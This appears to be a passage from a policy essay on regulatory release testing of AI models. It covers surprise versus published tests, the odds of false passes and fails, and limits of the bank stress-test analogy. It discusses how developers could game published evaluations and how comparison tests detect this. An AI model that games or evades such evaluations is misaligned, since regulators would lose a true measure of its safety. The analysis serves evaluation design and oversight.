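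Unscored surprise tests give the regulator a second measurement to compare with the published test. Researchers have caught gaming elsewhere with this kind of comparison, as when road tests exposed Volkswagen. If the model in the example failed 2 of 200 published questions and 10 of 200 surprise ones, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would fail 10 or more of 200 questions less than once in 10,000 tests. The regulator would not penalize the developer for questions it had no chance to prepare for, but would know that the published test had stopped working.

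A developer can ignore a surprise test that never counts. To prevent this, the regulator could announce that a large gap between the surprise and published test results will lead to a full investigation or a new published test. Because the surprise test would then have consequences, the regulator should also say in advance how large a gap it will act on.

For most kinds of harm, a published standard with held-out test items looks like the best basis for a release decision. Developers know what to aim for but can't easily train on the exact questions. For this to work, the regulator has to replace items and give developers some way to challenge a mistake, such as an independent reviewer who can see the questions. Surprise tests would take little extra work to add, since they could use the same pool of items.

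### How much depends on luck

Any test that draws questions at random will sometimes fail a safe model. Suppose the limit is again a 3% failure rate, and a model's true rate is 2% over all the questions the regulator might ask. On 200 random questions, the model would fail 4 on average and could fail up to 6 and still pass, but it would fail 7 or more about 11% of the time. On 2,000 questions, it could fail up to 60, and it would fail more than that only about one time in a thousand.

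A small draw makes the opposite mistake even more often. The table adds a model with a true rate of 4%, which ought to fail:

| Mistake | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a true rate of 2% fails | 11% | 0.1% |
| Model with a true rate of 4% passes | 31% | 1% |

The smaller test would also sometimes give equally safe developers different results. If two developers each had a model with a true rate of 2%, and the draws were independent, one would pass and the other would fail about 19% of the time.

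Allowing a second attempt on fresh questions, with 200 questions each time, would cut the safer model's chance of failing through bad luck from 11% to about 1%, but it would also raise the other model's chance of passing from 31% to 52%. A third attempt would raise that chance to 67%. Drawing more questions for a single test reduces both errors, so it is much better than unlimited retakes.

But larger draws use up the hidden questions faster if developers can record what they are asked. With a hidden pool of 12,000 questions, six separate draws of 200 would expose about 10% of the pool, and six draws of 2,000 would expose about two thirds. Double-blind testing would be especially valuable for large draws, since it could let a regulator ask more questions without giving them away.

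The figures also assume that each question adds new information. If the 2,000 questions covered only 200 situations, each worded ten ways, and the model responded the same way to all ten wordings, the result would be as unreliable as one from a 200-question test. A regulator should therefore publish the number of distinct situations as well as the number of questions.

Even a large random draw of questions can miss very rare failures. A model that passes all 2,000 questions could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar requests a day would produce 1,500 failures. When the failure is helping someone with a biological weapon, even one might be too many, so an evaluator looking for such dangers has to search for the model's worst behavior rather than measure its average over random questions.

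### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The Fed tested 32 banks in 2026, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Testing a random selection of those companies would save little money and could leave a dangerous model untested. A regulator also has less need for random selection with so few companies, because it can study each one closely and openly demand that the company fix what it neglects.

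Failure is also more abrupt for an AI developer than for a bank. A slightly worse stress test result makes a bank's required buffer only slightly larger, but a developer that fails a release test can't sell the model at all. Suppose a failed test delays release by 30 days and each day costs the developer $20 million, for a total of $600 million. For the model with a true failure rate of 2%, the expected cost of failing through bad luck is about $65 million with the 200-question test and about $600,000 with the 2,000-question test, so the developer should be glad to pay for the longer one.

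The delay from failing a random test may not deter a developer from skipping safety work, because that work can delay a release too. Suppose fixing a weakness takes 30 days, and the test has a one in five chance of finding it. If the test finds it, the developer loses 60 days to repairs and another test. Skipping the work then delays release by 12 days on average, compared with 30 for doing it, so a developer that only wants to release quickly will skip it. To deter that developer, the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to at least one in two or make a failure delay release by at least 150 days.

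A developer that dislikes risk enough might do the work anyway, but AI developers may be less cautious than banks. A developer may accept a one in five chance of delay if it thinks the first company to reach the next level of capability will take most of the market, or if it is a start-up that will run out of money unless its next model succeeds. These are guesses about motives, and they could be wrong for a company with a large business and a reputation to protect. A regulator shouldn't rely on developers' caution without evidence of it.

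Some AI test questions are dangerous in themselves. A detailed question about making a pathogen more contagious might help someone hurt people, even without the answer. The Fed's stress test equations don't carry that risk, though they can help a bank game the test. A regulator therefore has a reason to hide dangerous questions whether or not developers would game the test. It also can't safely publish them after the exam, though it could publish an old stress test model.

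This is a reason to hide those questions, but not the other details of the test. A regulator could still publish the kinds of help a model must refuse to give, the passing threshold, the number of distinct situations and the grading rules. It could also offer harmless practice questions of the same form, and let reviewers with security clearance examine the real ones when a developer disputes its result.
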